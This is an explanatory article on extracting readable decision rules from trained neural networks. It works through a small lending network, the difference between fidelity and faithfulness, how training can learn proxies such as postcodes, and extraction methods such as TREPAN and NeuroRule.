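# Reading, reusing and answering for the decision rules that neural networks learn

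## Patterns, rules and a lending network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an output through many small sums. Training on past cases, rather than a programmer, sets the coefficients in those sums. A network trained on old loans can therefore sort new applicants into likely and unlikely payers even though nobody has written down the reasons for the sorting. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to recover such reasons in a form that people can read. This field is called rule extraction, and *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) reviews it.

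An auditor needs the readable rule to check, for instance, whether applicants are refused because of the street they live in. A lender may want to reuse the rule in a simpler program or a later network, perhaps with one condition changed. The lender may also need it to answer for refusals, since US law requires creditors to tell each refused applicant what the decision was based on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this duty as its test case.

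### What a network computes

The building block of a network is the unit, or neuron: one number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the recipe. Multiply each incoming number by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum z is 0.87. The network then applies a nonlinear function to z. The simplest, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

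Without this nonlinear step, stacking units in layers would gain nothing, because a sum of sums is just another sum. A single unit with a cut-off on its output can only divide the inputs along a straight line, and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that it cannot compute some very simple conditions, such as "exactly one of these two things is true". Two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, are enough to compute this condition. In Jurafsky and Martin's solution, the first is max(0, x1 + x2), the second is max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. If exactly one of the two things is true, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. If both are true, it is 2 − 2 = 0, and if neither is true, it is also 0.

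Where the task calls for a yes or a no, a threshold on the final number, the score, supplies it.

### The lending network

Suppose that a lender records three facts about each applicant, and writes each of them as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

- I: the applicant has a steady income.
- D: the applicant has defaulted on a loan in the past.
- P: the applicant lives in a postcode with many defaults.

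The lender's network has two hidden units and one score:

h1 = max(0, I − D)

h2 = max(0, P + D − I)

score = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5

The lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. If all three facts hold for an applicant (written 111), then h1 = max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 and h2 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the score is 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the lender refuses. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight different applicants, and the same arithmetic works for each.

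| Applicant (I, D, P) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approved |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | refused |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | refused |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | −3.5 | refused |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | approved |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | approved |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approved |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | refused |

The weights here were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, whereas a real network would learn them in training. The table is still a complete account of what this network does with every possible applicant. Some of it looks odd at first. An applicant with no income and no default (000) gets the loan, but the same applicant in a worse postcode (001) does not. For an applicant with a steady income and no default, the worse postcode (101 instead of 100) changes neither the decision nor the score. A one-sentence rule covers all eight rows, but neither the weights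 nor the table shows it.

### Patterns and rules

A pattern is a statistical regularity in the training data. For example, people in certain postcodes may have missed more payments than people elsewhere. This pattern describes past borrowers, can be strong or weak, and does not by itself commit anyone to refusing a loan. A decision rule is a condition on the input that determines, or at least shifts, the output, such as "Refuse anyone with a past default".

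When a lender writes a rule down, a reader can find it in one place, dispute it, or strike out a clause and foresee the result. A network has no single place where it stores a pattern. In the lending network, the postcode enters h2 with a weight of 1, and h2 enters the score with a weight of −2. The effect of those two weights on an applicant depends on income and past defaults, because the network combines all three facts in one sum before applying the ReLU. Different sets of weights can also produce the same decisions. Replacing the score with 4·h1 − 4·h2 + 1 doubles every score but leaves every decision unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about networks for the logical functions AND and OR, which infinitely many sets of weights would implement. Many different networks could therefore share the rule that a reader is looking for.

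A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either in one unit or in a direction across many units (a particular weighted combination of their values). For example, the unit h1 equals 1 for applicants with a steady income and no past default, and 0 for everyone else. The lender's records have no column for that combination, whereas I, D and P are inputs.

A proxy is an input that predicts the outcome because it correlates with something else, often a protected trait such as ethnicity. A postcode, for example, may predict missed payments because it correlates with low wages or, in a segregated city, with ethnicity. A network that receives the postcode but no information about ethnicity can still produce more refusals for one group than for another.

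### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

The usual way to get a readable rule is to build a surrogate, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a rule list, fitted to imitate a complex one. There are three separate ways to judge how good a surrogate is.

Accuracy compares a model's outputs with what really happened: it is the share of cases that the model gets right. Fidelity compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x and g(x) for the surrogate's. Then, over n inputs,

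fidelity = (1/n) · Σ m(x), where m(x) = 1 if g(x) = f(x), and 0 otherwise.

A description of a network is faithful if it names what actually causes the network's output. The usual wording, that a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020).

The lending network shows how fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness differ. Suppose the lender's test file holds only four applicants, 000, 100, 011 and 111, so everyone in it with a past default also lives in a high-default postcode. An analyst proposes the surrogate "refuse anyone with a past default". It approves the first two applicants and refuses the last two, exactly as the network does, so its fidelity is 1. Suppose also that everyone except 011 would have repaid. The surrogate reproduces the network's mistake of refusing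 111, so both have an accuracy of 0.75. But the surrogate is not faithful, because it leaves out postcodes. The network refuses applicant 001, who has never defaulted, so a high-default postcode can cause a refusal on its own.

Testing the surrogate on all eight applicants would have exposed the fault, since its fidelity drops to 6/8. But even full agreement would not have shown that the surrogate captures the causes of the network's decisions. A printed copy of the table has a fidelity of 1 and identifies no causes. Jacovi and Goldberg list assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, including that two models with the same predictions must share the same reasoning, but they do not endorse that assumption.

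Accuracy and fidelity differ just as clearly in measurements on real data. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from networks with at most 40 hidden units. On a heart-disease task, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. With only two possible answers, one model must be right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right on about 4.3% of cases and the tree alone on about 1.6%. On a second task, on DNA sequences, the tree gave the correct answer more often (87.6% of cases) than it gave the same answer as its network (85.7%).

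The opposite happened in *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), which fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The outputs are amounts of money, so the measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. On the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and a plain linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. Most of what the network computed was close to linear, but its advantage over the linear model came from the nonlinear part, which the surrogate lost.

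A fidelity figure also depends on which inputs it is averaged over. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a network on an artificial task with two classes, picked 50 points where it gave either class a probability of about one half, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point and 0.109 in its immediate surroundings. The wider average therefore understated the error near the borderline. This is a problem for a lender because borderline applicants presumably have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

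Agreement about outputs is even weaker evidence about causes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions to test whether one model can stand in for another. They measured how closely two models' leanings towards yes or no correlated, then deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and measured whether the same deletions moved both models. The median agreement (r², where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Part of the first figure arises because both models often know the right answer, and on questions that both got right the gap could reverse. Still, the kind of pooled agreement that a fidelity score reports was a poor guide to which sentences mattered.

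Faithfulness is harder to measure than the other two, and its tests can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compare several tests, including sufficiency (keep only the inputs that the explanation names and check whether the output stays the same) and comprehensiveness (remove those inputs and check whether the output changes). They show that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Applicant 011 shows how the tests can conflict, if removing an input means setting it to 0. Suppose the explanation for the refusal names only the past default. Keeping only the default gives applicant 010, whom the lender also refuses, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. Removing the default gives applicant 001, whom the lender also refuses, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test. An explanation that names both the default and the postcode passes both tests, because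 removing them gives applicant 000, who gets the loan. An applicant told only about the default could clear it, apply again and be refused again.

How convincing an explanation sounds is a separate matter, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case. They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an approximation loses information by definition, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. Usage in the field is loose. Shanklin and colleagues note that some writers treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is closer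 to fidelity in the sense above.

The right measure depends on what the rule is for. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates two tasks of rule extraction, one judged by fidelity and the other mainly by accuracy on new cases. Accuracy is enough for a lender who only wants a good rule to reuse. An auditor or a refused applicant needs fidelity, because they want to know how the network reached its decision, and a rule the network does not follow can't tell them that, however accurate it is.

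### Why the table does not scale

Eight rows are enough to list every output of the lending network. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the table, so thirty inputs make more than a billion rows. Craven and Shavlik's DNA task, the one with 85.7% fidelity, had 57 inputs, and its table would need about 144 quadrillion rows even if each input could take only two values.

Reading the weights directly is impractical in larger networks. The lending network has eight nonzero weights, counting the constant 0.5. Eshbaugh's small research networks had between 48 and 128 hidden units. Networks in practical use commonly have thousands of units, and the largest have vastly more, with billions of weights. The open models that Chlenski and colleagues tested have from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Nobody can list every input to such a network, so any claim about its rule has to rest on a sample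 of inputs or on an analysis of the weights and units.

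## How training turns patterns in data into rules

Training starts from small random weights and changes them step by step so that the network's outputs fit past cases better. The standard method is gradient descent, which can be worked through on paper with a single unit and data on ten borrowers.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a lender's file on ten past borrowers records whether each one's outgoings exceed their income and whether they live in a postcode the lender has flagged for many defaults. Suppose also that excess outgoings cause defaults, while the postcode is only a proxy.

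| Number of borrowers | Outgoings exceed income | Flagged postcode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | defaulted |
| 1 | no | yes | defaulted |
| 1 | no | no | defaulted |
| 1 | no | yes | repaid |
| 4 | no | no | repaid |

A logistic unit computes the weighted sum z and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which serves here as the estimated probability of repayment. Write y = 1 for a borrower who repaid and y = 0 for one who defaulted. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is −log p for the first and −log(1 − p) for the second. The slope of the average loss with respect to a weight is the gradient:

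gradient = mean of (p − y)·x

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times a step size, from the weight.

With all weights at 0, z is 0 and p is 0.5 for everyone. The error p − y is then +0.5 for each defaulter and −0.5 for each repayer. The postcode flag is on for four defaulters and one repayer, so its gradient is (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5)/10 = 0.15. Outgoings exceed income for three defaulters and no repayers, which gives a gradient of 3 × 0.5/10 = 0.15. With a step size of 1, both weights move to −0.15. The proxy and the cause get the same weight after the first step because the gradient depends only on how often each fact occurs with each outcome.

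At the second step, the gradients differ slightly, at 0.128 for outgoings and 0.120 for the postcode. The three borrowers with both flags contribute equally to the two gradients. The other two borrowers in flagged postcodes, one defaulter and one repayer, cancelled out in the first step. Now the unit gives both of them less than a 50% chance of repaying, so its error is larger for the repayer, which reduces the postcode gradient. If training continues, the weight on outgoings falls without limit, since nobody with that flag repaid, while the postcode weight settles near −1.39. The postcode therefore remains in the rule as a proxy, and for an applicant whose outgoings are in order, living in a flagged postcode still lowers the estimated chance of repaying from 80% to 50%.

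### What decides which pattern wins

Frequency matters because the gradient is an average over all cases. If only one of the ten borrowers had outgoings above their income, and that borrower defaulted, the first gradient would be 0.05, a third of the postcode's, even though the pattern would still have no exceptions. Language models, which predict the next word of a text, learn in a similar order. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), they first learn common words and short word sequences, and only gradually learn rarer patterns and those that span long distances.

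Some patterns are also easier to pick up than others. Suppose the lender's file also records the district, the nearest branch and the telephone prefix, and all three match the postcode flag exactly. Each of the four columns then gets a weight of −0.15 in the first step, so together they lower z by 0.60, while outgoings lower it by only 0.15. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it, from its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the outcome. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one that matters. Its experiments used artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input. Networks trained on these data relied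 on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Models without a nonlinear step were nearly free of this bias, one hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it worse.

An early lead can last partly because one pattern can reduce the errors that another would have learned from. Once the postcode weight has brought p close to 0 for the three borrowers with both flags, p − y is also close to 0 for them, so little error is left to move the weight on outgoings. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes this effect, known as gradient starvation, in image networks that rely on a few coarse features even though finer ones predict better.

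Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, also changes the outcome. Suppose the lender adds 0.05 times the sum of the two squared weights to the loss. Training then produces weights of about −0.83 for outgoings and −0.76 for the postcode. The penalty keeps the weight on the cause close to the weight on the proxy. Either fact alone now brings the estimated chance of repaying below one half, so a lender with a cut-off at one half would refuse people for their postcode.

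The amount of training data can determine whether a network learns a shortcut or a better rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer. Its colour, which is much easier to learn, matched the answer in 75% of the images. To find out what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many.

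They explain the switch by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the data:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per case that the rule leaves unexplained

N is the number of training cases. A colour rule that is right 75% of the time leaves about 0.81 bits per case unexplained, and the shape rule leaves none. If describing the colour rule took 100 bits and the shape rule 2,000 (invented figures), the shape rule would need fewer bits in total after about 2,340 images. Marty and colleagues estimated the bits needed to describe each rule from how quickly a network learns each feature by itself. Across all their set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

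More data sometimes led networks to a less sound rule. In a second set-up, shape was right only 85% of the time, and each image carried one of 100 watermarks that revealed how to read the colours. Networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size, but switched to the watermarks when they had enough images to memorise the watermarks. For a lender, this means more training data can displace a crude proxy but still introduce a complicated one. The evidence comes from toy images and networks with two hidden layers, and Marty and colleagues note that real tasks have many partly predictive features that a network may blend.

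A network may still learn a pattern that its decisions ignore. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the class perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not affect their decisions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task, examined the top-ranked components of what networks had learned, and found that the networks do learn the vehicle half. Finding a feature inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network's decisions depend on that feature.

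### Many narrow rules or one algorithm

Arithmetic is useful for studying what kind of rule training produces, because the correct rule is known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models on short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the value of one unit at a time with its value from a different problem, and recorded how much the answer's probability changed. About 200 units per layer in the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to keep answering correctly.

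Most of these units respond to a narrow pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within some range. No single unit computes 158, but the model reaches it because many units each raise its score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the most important units into the paper's heuristic types.

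They then tested the account by ablation, which means replacing a unit's value with a fixed one (here 0) to see whether the output changes. Ablating all units of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which that heuristic applies, and by less on other sums. In a model with saved copies from earlier in training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an older mechanism.

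Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so on a clock with 23 hours, 15 + 12 gives 4. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden units on this task. Each unit's weights, listed in the order of the input numbers, traced a cosine wave with a single frequency.

Waves suit the task because a number j can stand for an angle ωj, with ω = 2πk/23 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 23 do. In the version that He and colleagues analyse mathematically, a hidden unit squares its sum:

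(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))²

Multiplied out, this contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), which depends on the sum x + y. The phase φ is the unit's own shift along the wave. The weight from the unit to each candidate answer j is another cosine, cos(ωj + 2φ), with exactly twice that shift. Over many units with evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted terms cancel, and the score of candidate j is proportional to

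cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ½·cos(ω(2x − j)) + ½·cos(ω(2y − j))

Adding up the 11 possible frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of 10.5. For 15 + 12, that answer is 4. Two wrong answers, 7 (from 15 + 15) and 1 (from 12 + 12), score 4.75 each, and all other numbers score −1. The units together get every pair right, although a single unit is unreliable.

This algorithm comes from statistics in the data, much as the postcode weight did. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) writes the leading terms of the gradient as conditional statistics of the training data, and shows that for modular addition these terms separate into nearly independent frequencies. When a network is trained on only some of the pairs, it first memorises them and gives correct answers for the others much later, a delay known as grokking. According to He and colleagues, the later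 stages result from weight decay, a form of regularisation that prunes the memorised detail. The same kind of penalty preserved the proxy in the example of the ten borrowers, but here it helps the general rule to emerge.

Ablation alone cannot distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm, because damaging either one produces wrong answers. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) located the most influential activations in three language models and replaced them all at once. At least 97.6% of the eligible correct arithmetic answers became wrong. This shows that the models need those activations, but not which procedure they belong to. Selective damage is more informative. If a model uses a bag of heuristics, removing one type of unit should mainly hurt the sums that it covers, as Nikankin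 and colleagues found. The best evidence for an algorithm is a formula that accounts for the weights and predicts the output on every input. For modular addition with 23 numbers, a reader can check the formula on all 529 pairs.

Another test is to give a model cases outside its training range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small language model with extra training in arithmetic. The model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on, even when its internal representation of the sum had improved. A procedure for adding column by column would have worked on the longer numbers too.

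The evidence on language models is still mixed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of units compute each digit of a result, and takes this as a sign of structured computation beyond heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that its tests do not rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in one model. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the heuristic types themselves, and that their models read a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes work on separate digits harder. The bag-of-heuristics account is well supported for the short sums they tested. Whole programs have so far been found mainly in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on a single task.

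### Reading a decision as a weighing of past cases

A lender might explain a refusal by pointing to similar borrowers who defaulted, without stating any rule. Case-based decision theory, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995, describes decisions this way. The decision maker weights each past case by its relevance and chooses the action with the best weighted record. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* whether a trained network's decisions can take the same form.

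Their method keeps the values of the last hidden layer, φ(x), and discards the network's own output weights. For each possible action a, it fits a new linear score to the returns r(a), which state how well that action would have turned out in each past case. The fitted score is then a sum over the n past cases:

Q(x, a) = α1(x)·r1(a) + … + αn(x)·rn(a)

αi(x) = φ(xi)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

The coefficient αi(x) measures how much weight case i gets for applicant x. It compares the hidden values of the two. The matrix G, the sum of φ(xi)φ(xi)ᵀ over all past cases, corrects for how large those values are across the file and how much they overlap.

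The lending network is small enough to try this on. Suppose the past cases are 100, 101, 001 and 011, with hidden values (h1, h2) of (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). G then has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For a new applicant 111, with hidden values (0, 1), the coefficients on the past cases are 0, 0, 1/5 and 2/5. Approval scores +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not, and refusal scores 0. If 001 repaid and 011 defaulted, approving 111 scores 1/5 − 2/5 = −1/5. This is less than the 0 for refusal, so weighing the past cases leads to the same decision as the network, which refuses 111.

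The case-based reading holds under two conditions. First, no coefficient may be negative, because a negative one would make a borrower's repayment count against approving a similar applicant. The lending network always meets this condition, since h1 and h2 are never both above 0. Second, the fitted score must lead to the same action as the network's original score. Yan and colleagues prove that it does whenever the winning action leads by more than twice the largest gap between the fitted and original scores. The reading fails for applicant 000, whose hidden values are both 0. Every coefficient is therefore 0, and no past case supports the approval, which comes entirely from the constant 0.5 in the network's score.

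On real inputs, agreement was high but the coefficients had the wrong signs. In a task built on 30,000 credit card records, the fitted score chose the same action as the network in 95.3% of test cases, and the proof guaranteed agreement in 79.9%. Yan and colleagues checked the coefficients for 250 inputs in another task, on bids in an electricity market. All 250 inputs had negative coefficients, so none met the first condition.

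Caution is also needed because Yan and colleagues constructed the returns themselves, since no file records what would have happened under the action not taken. The decomposition is a property of the linear fit and exists even for an untrained network. In a controlled test, a quarter of the way through training, the fit already matched the network's scores closely (R² = 0.98), but only about two thirds of the 30 cases with the largest coefficients were also among the final 30. When the researchers removed the ten strongest supporting cases and fitted the scores again, the winning action's lead barely changed. A list of "the borrowers who decided your case" would therefore be a poor account of what caused the decision, even if its arithmetic were exact.

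### Different rules from the same data

More than one rule fits the data on the ten borrowers. "Refuse if outgoings exceed income" is right about eight of them, catching three defaulters and approving all five repayers. "Refuse if the postcode is flagged" is also right about eight, catching four defaulters and approving four repayers. But the two rules give different decisions for two people, one of whom repaid. Researchers call this underspecification. The data and the measure of success don't determine which rule a network should learn, so the result depends on other things, such as the starting weights or the sample of borrowers.

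Training can produce different mechanisms even for a task with a known compact algorithm. In modular addition, He and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate in each unit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that changing the training settings could lead to a different mechanism for the same task. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training need not make a single unit settle on one frequency. These networks may differ only internally and still give the same answers. Such differences matter most to the people affected by a network if they also change its decisions.

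Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it in two steps. They collect the models whose accuracy lies within a chosen margin of the best one, a collection known as the Rashomon set. Then they compute a conflict ratio for each person:

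conflict ratio = (number of models on the minority side) / (number of models)

The ratio is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If the set contains only the two rules above, the ratio is 0.5 for two of the ten borrowers and 0 for the other eight.

On COMPAS, a set of US records used to predict reoffending, Frohnapfel and colleagues compared more than two million small decision trees of similar accuracy. About 52% of the people received conflicting predictions, and even 500 ordinarily trained trees conflicted on 48%. These figures count a person if even one model's prediction differs, so they overstate how many cases are really in doubt. A separate test on artificial data showed that conflict can also be understated. Comparing models that shared one training sample and differed only in their settings missed much of the conflict, and resampling the training data revealed more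 of it.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) shows that high multiplicity is not inevitable. It examined 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons and found that many similarly accurate models had clearly different coefficients but disagreed about individuals far less often than in the theoretical worst case. The models were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

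*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions from equally accurate models vary most near the decision boundary, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. An applicant refused by one model may have grounds to contest the refusal if an equally accurate model would approve them.

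## Extracting rules by querying the network

Anyone who can run a trained network can test it on any input, including made-up applicants, and collect as many input-output pairs as they like without looking at its weights. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* calls methods that use only these pairs "pedagogical". They work with any model that returns outputs.

The analyst chooses a set of inputs, records the network's output for each, and fits a rule list or a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a decision) to those outputs. The analyst then prunes the tree, removing questions that make no difference, and measures fidelity on fresh inputs, because a large enough tree can memorise the cases it was fitted to.

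An example in *ReasonX* (2026) implements the core of this method in five lines of code, which train a network, use it to label the records, and fit a decision tree at most three questions deep to those labels. The only change from ordinary tree learning is that the network's labels replace the real outcomes.

### The rule in the lending network

The lending network has only eight possible applicants, so an analyst can query it on all of them. A tree with one question, such as "steady income?", agrees with the network on six of the eight. Adding a second question to each branch leaves fidelity at 6/8, because applicants 110 and 111 still share a leaf, as do 000 and 001, and the network's decisions differ within each pair. A third level separates each pair and raises fidelity to 8/8, but the tree then has five questions. An analyst who stopped as soon as fidelity failed to rise would have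 kept the one-question tree.

Counting gives a shorter answer. Three facts speak for an applicant: a steady income, no past default, and a postcode that is not flagged. The four approved applicants have two or three of these in their favour, and the four refused ones have one or none. The whole table therefore reduces to one sentence:

*Approve if at least two of these hold: steady income, no past default, postcode not flagged.*

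This explains the rows that looked odd. Applicant 000 has no income but scores two points, and a worse postcode removes one of them. Applicant 100 has all three points and can lose one without changing the decision.

A condition of this kind is an M-of-N rule: it holds if at least M of N listed conditions hold. Written with AND and OR, the same rule is longer:

(income AND no default) OR (income AND good postcode) OR (no default AND good postcode)

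Three conditions have become six, and the difference grows quickly. Writing out an M-of-N rule takes one AND-combination for every way of choosing M conditions from N, so "at least five of ten" becomes 252 combinations of five conditions each, or 1,260 conditions in all. None of the combinations can be dropped, because an applicant who meets only the five conditions in one combination is approved through that combination alone. The space saved by the M-of-N form depends on the conditions counting equally. A lender who required a steady income plus either of the other two facts would need a second test.

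The queries covered every possible applicant, so the two-of-three rule matches the network exactly. This does not show that the network itself works by counting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this equality on every input from fidelity measured on a sample. For models that combine many decision trees, one algorithm finds the smallest single tree with identical outputs, but the search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

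### How TREPAN grows a tree

The trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted in 1995 came from a program called TREPAN, which Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes in more detail. TREPAN first replaces the outcomes in the training file with the network's answers and starts with a tree that has no questions. It then repeatedly picks the branch end where another question could do most good:

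priority = (share of cases that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there)

If a branch end receives 40% of cases and its fidelity is 0.9, its priority is 0.04. Another that receives 10% of cases and has a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data at this point, because each question leaves fewer cases for the questions below it. TREPAN makes up the shortage by inventing cases and querying the network about them. In the 1995 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any question. Suppose that 60 past applicants have no steady income and a past default, and that 30% of them live in flagged postcodes. TREPAN would invent another 940 applicants with no steady income and a past default, flag each one's postcode with a probability of 0.3, and query the network about them. In the lending network, these would only repeat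 applicants 010 and 011, but in a network with dozens of inputs they would show what the network does where there are few past applicants.

If an M-of-N question lies on the path, TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, until enough hold. It then draws values for the remaining inputs. For a continuous input, such as age, it draws from a smoothed version of the values in the file.

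To choose a question, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries to extend it. Each step adds a condition and either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one. TREPAN scores questions by information gain, the number of bits by which a question reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. On the eight applicants, "steady income" gains 0.19 bits and "both steady income and no default" gains 0.31. Adding the postcode while keeping M at 2 gives the two-of-three rule, which gains 1 bit and removes all uncertainty. Searching so many possible questions can fit accidents of the sample, so a statistical test blocks extensions that hardly change how the cases divide.

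A branch ends when the network's answers there are almost certainly all the same. If every answer so far agrees, the number of cases needed is

n = z²·(1 − ε)/ε

Here ε is the share of exceptions the analyst will tolerate, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε = 0.05, 52 unanimous answers are enough. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit the user sets. Finally, TREPAN prunes any group of branches that all lead to the same decision, which shortens the tree without changing its output.

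When limited to 15 questions, the trees gave the same answers as their networks on 95.9% of test cases in a congressional voting task and 92.4% in a protein-coding DNA task. The DNA tree had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 in a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data. The DNA tree's questions were more complex, but they contained only 36 conditions in total.

### Which inputs to query

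The choice of queries affects both the extracted rule and its fidelity score. For instance, the lender's file of four applicants did not show the effect of postcodes because it lacked applicant 001.

Sampling uniformly from all possible inputs avoids such gaps, but much of the tree then covers cases that never occur. Craven compared uniform sampling with TREPAN's usual method, which draws inputs that resemble the data, on six classification tasks. Uniform sampling gave considerably lower fidelity on three. Using no generated inputs also lowered fidelity on three, though not the same three.

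Imitating the data can also fail. TREPAN draws each input separately, so it can miss dependencies between inputs. If steady earners rarely live in flagged postcodes, for example, separate draws will still produce many who do. In one of Craven's tasks, whose inputs had many known dependencies, the invented cases were so misleading that dropping them raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

### NeuroRule and its two objectives

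TREPAN adds one question at a time and does not revise earlier ones. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches over whole rule sets instead. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this class". A condition compares an input, possibly multiplied by a number or raised to a power, with a threshold or another input. When several rules apply, each adds its coefficient to the total for its class, and the rule set predicts the class with the highest total. A default rule covers cases where no other rule applies.

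The search imitates evolution, keeping a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations. It makes new sets by joining parts of two existing ones or merging rules that lead to the same class. Random mutations then shift a threshold, add or delete a condition, or reorder the rules. The program discards mutations that produce contradictions, such as "age below 20 and above 30".

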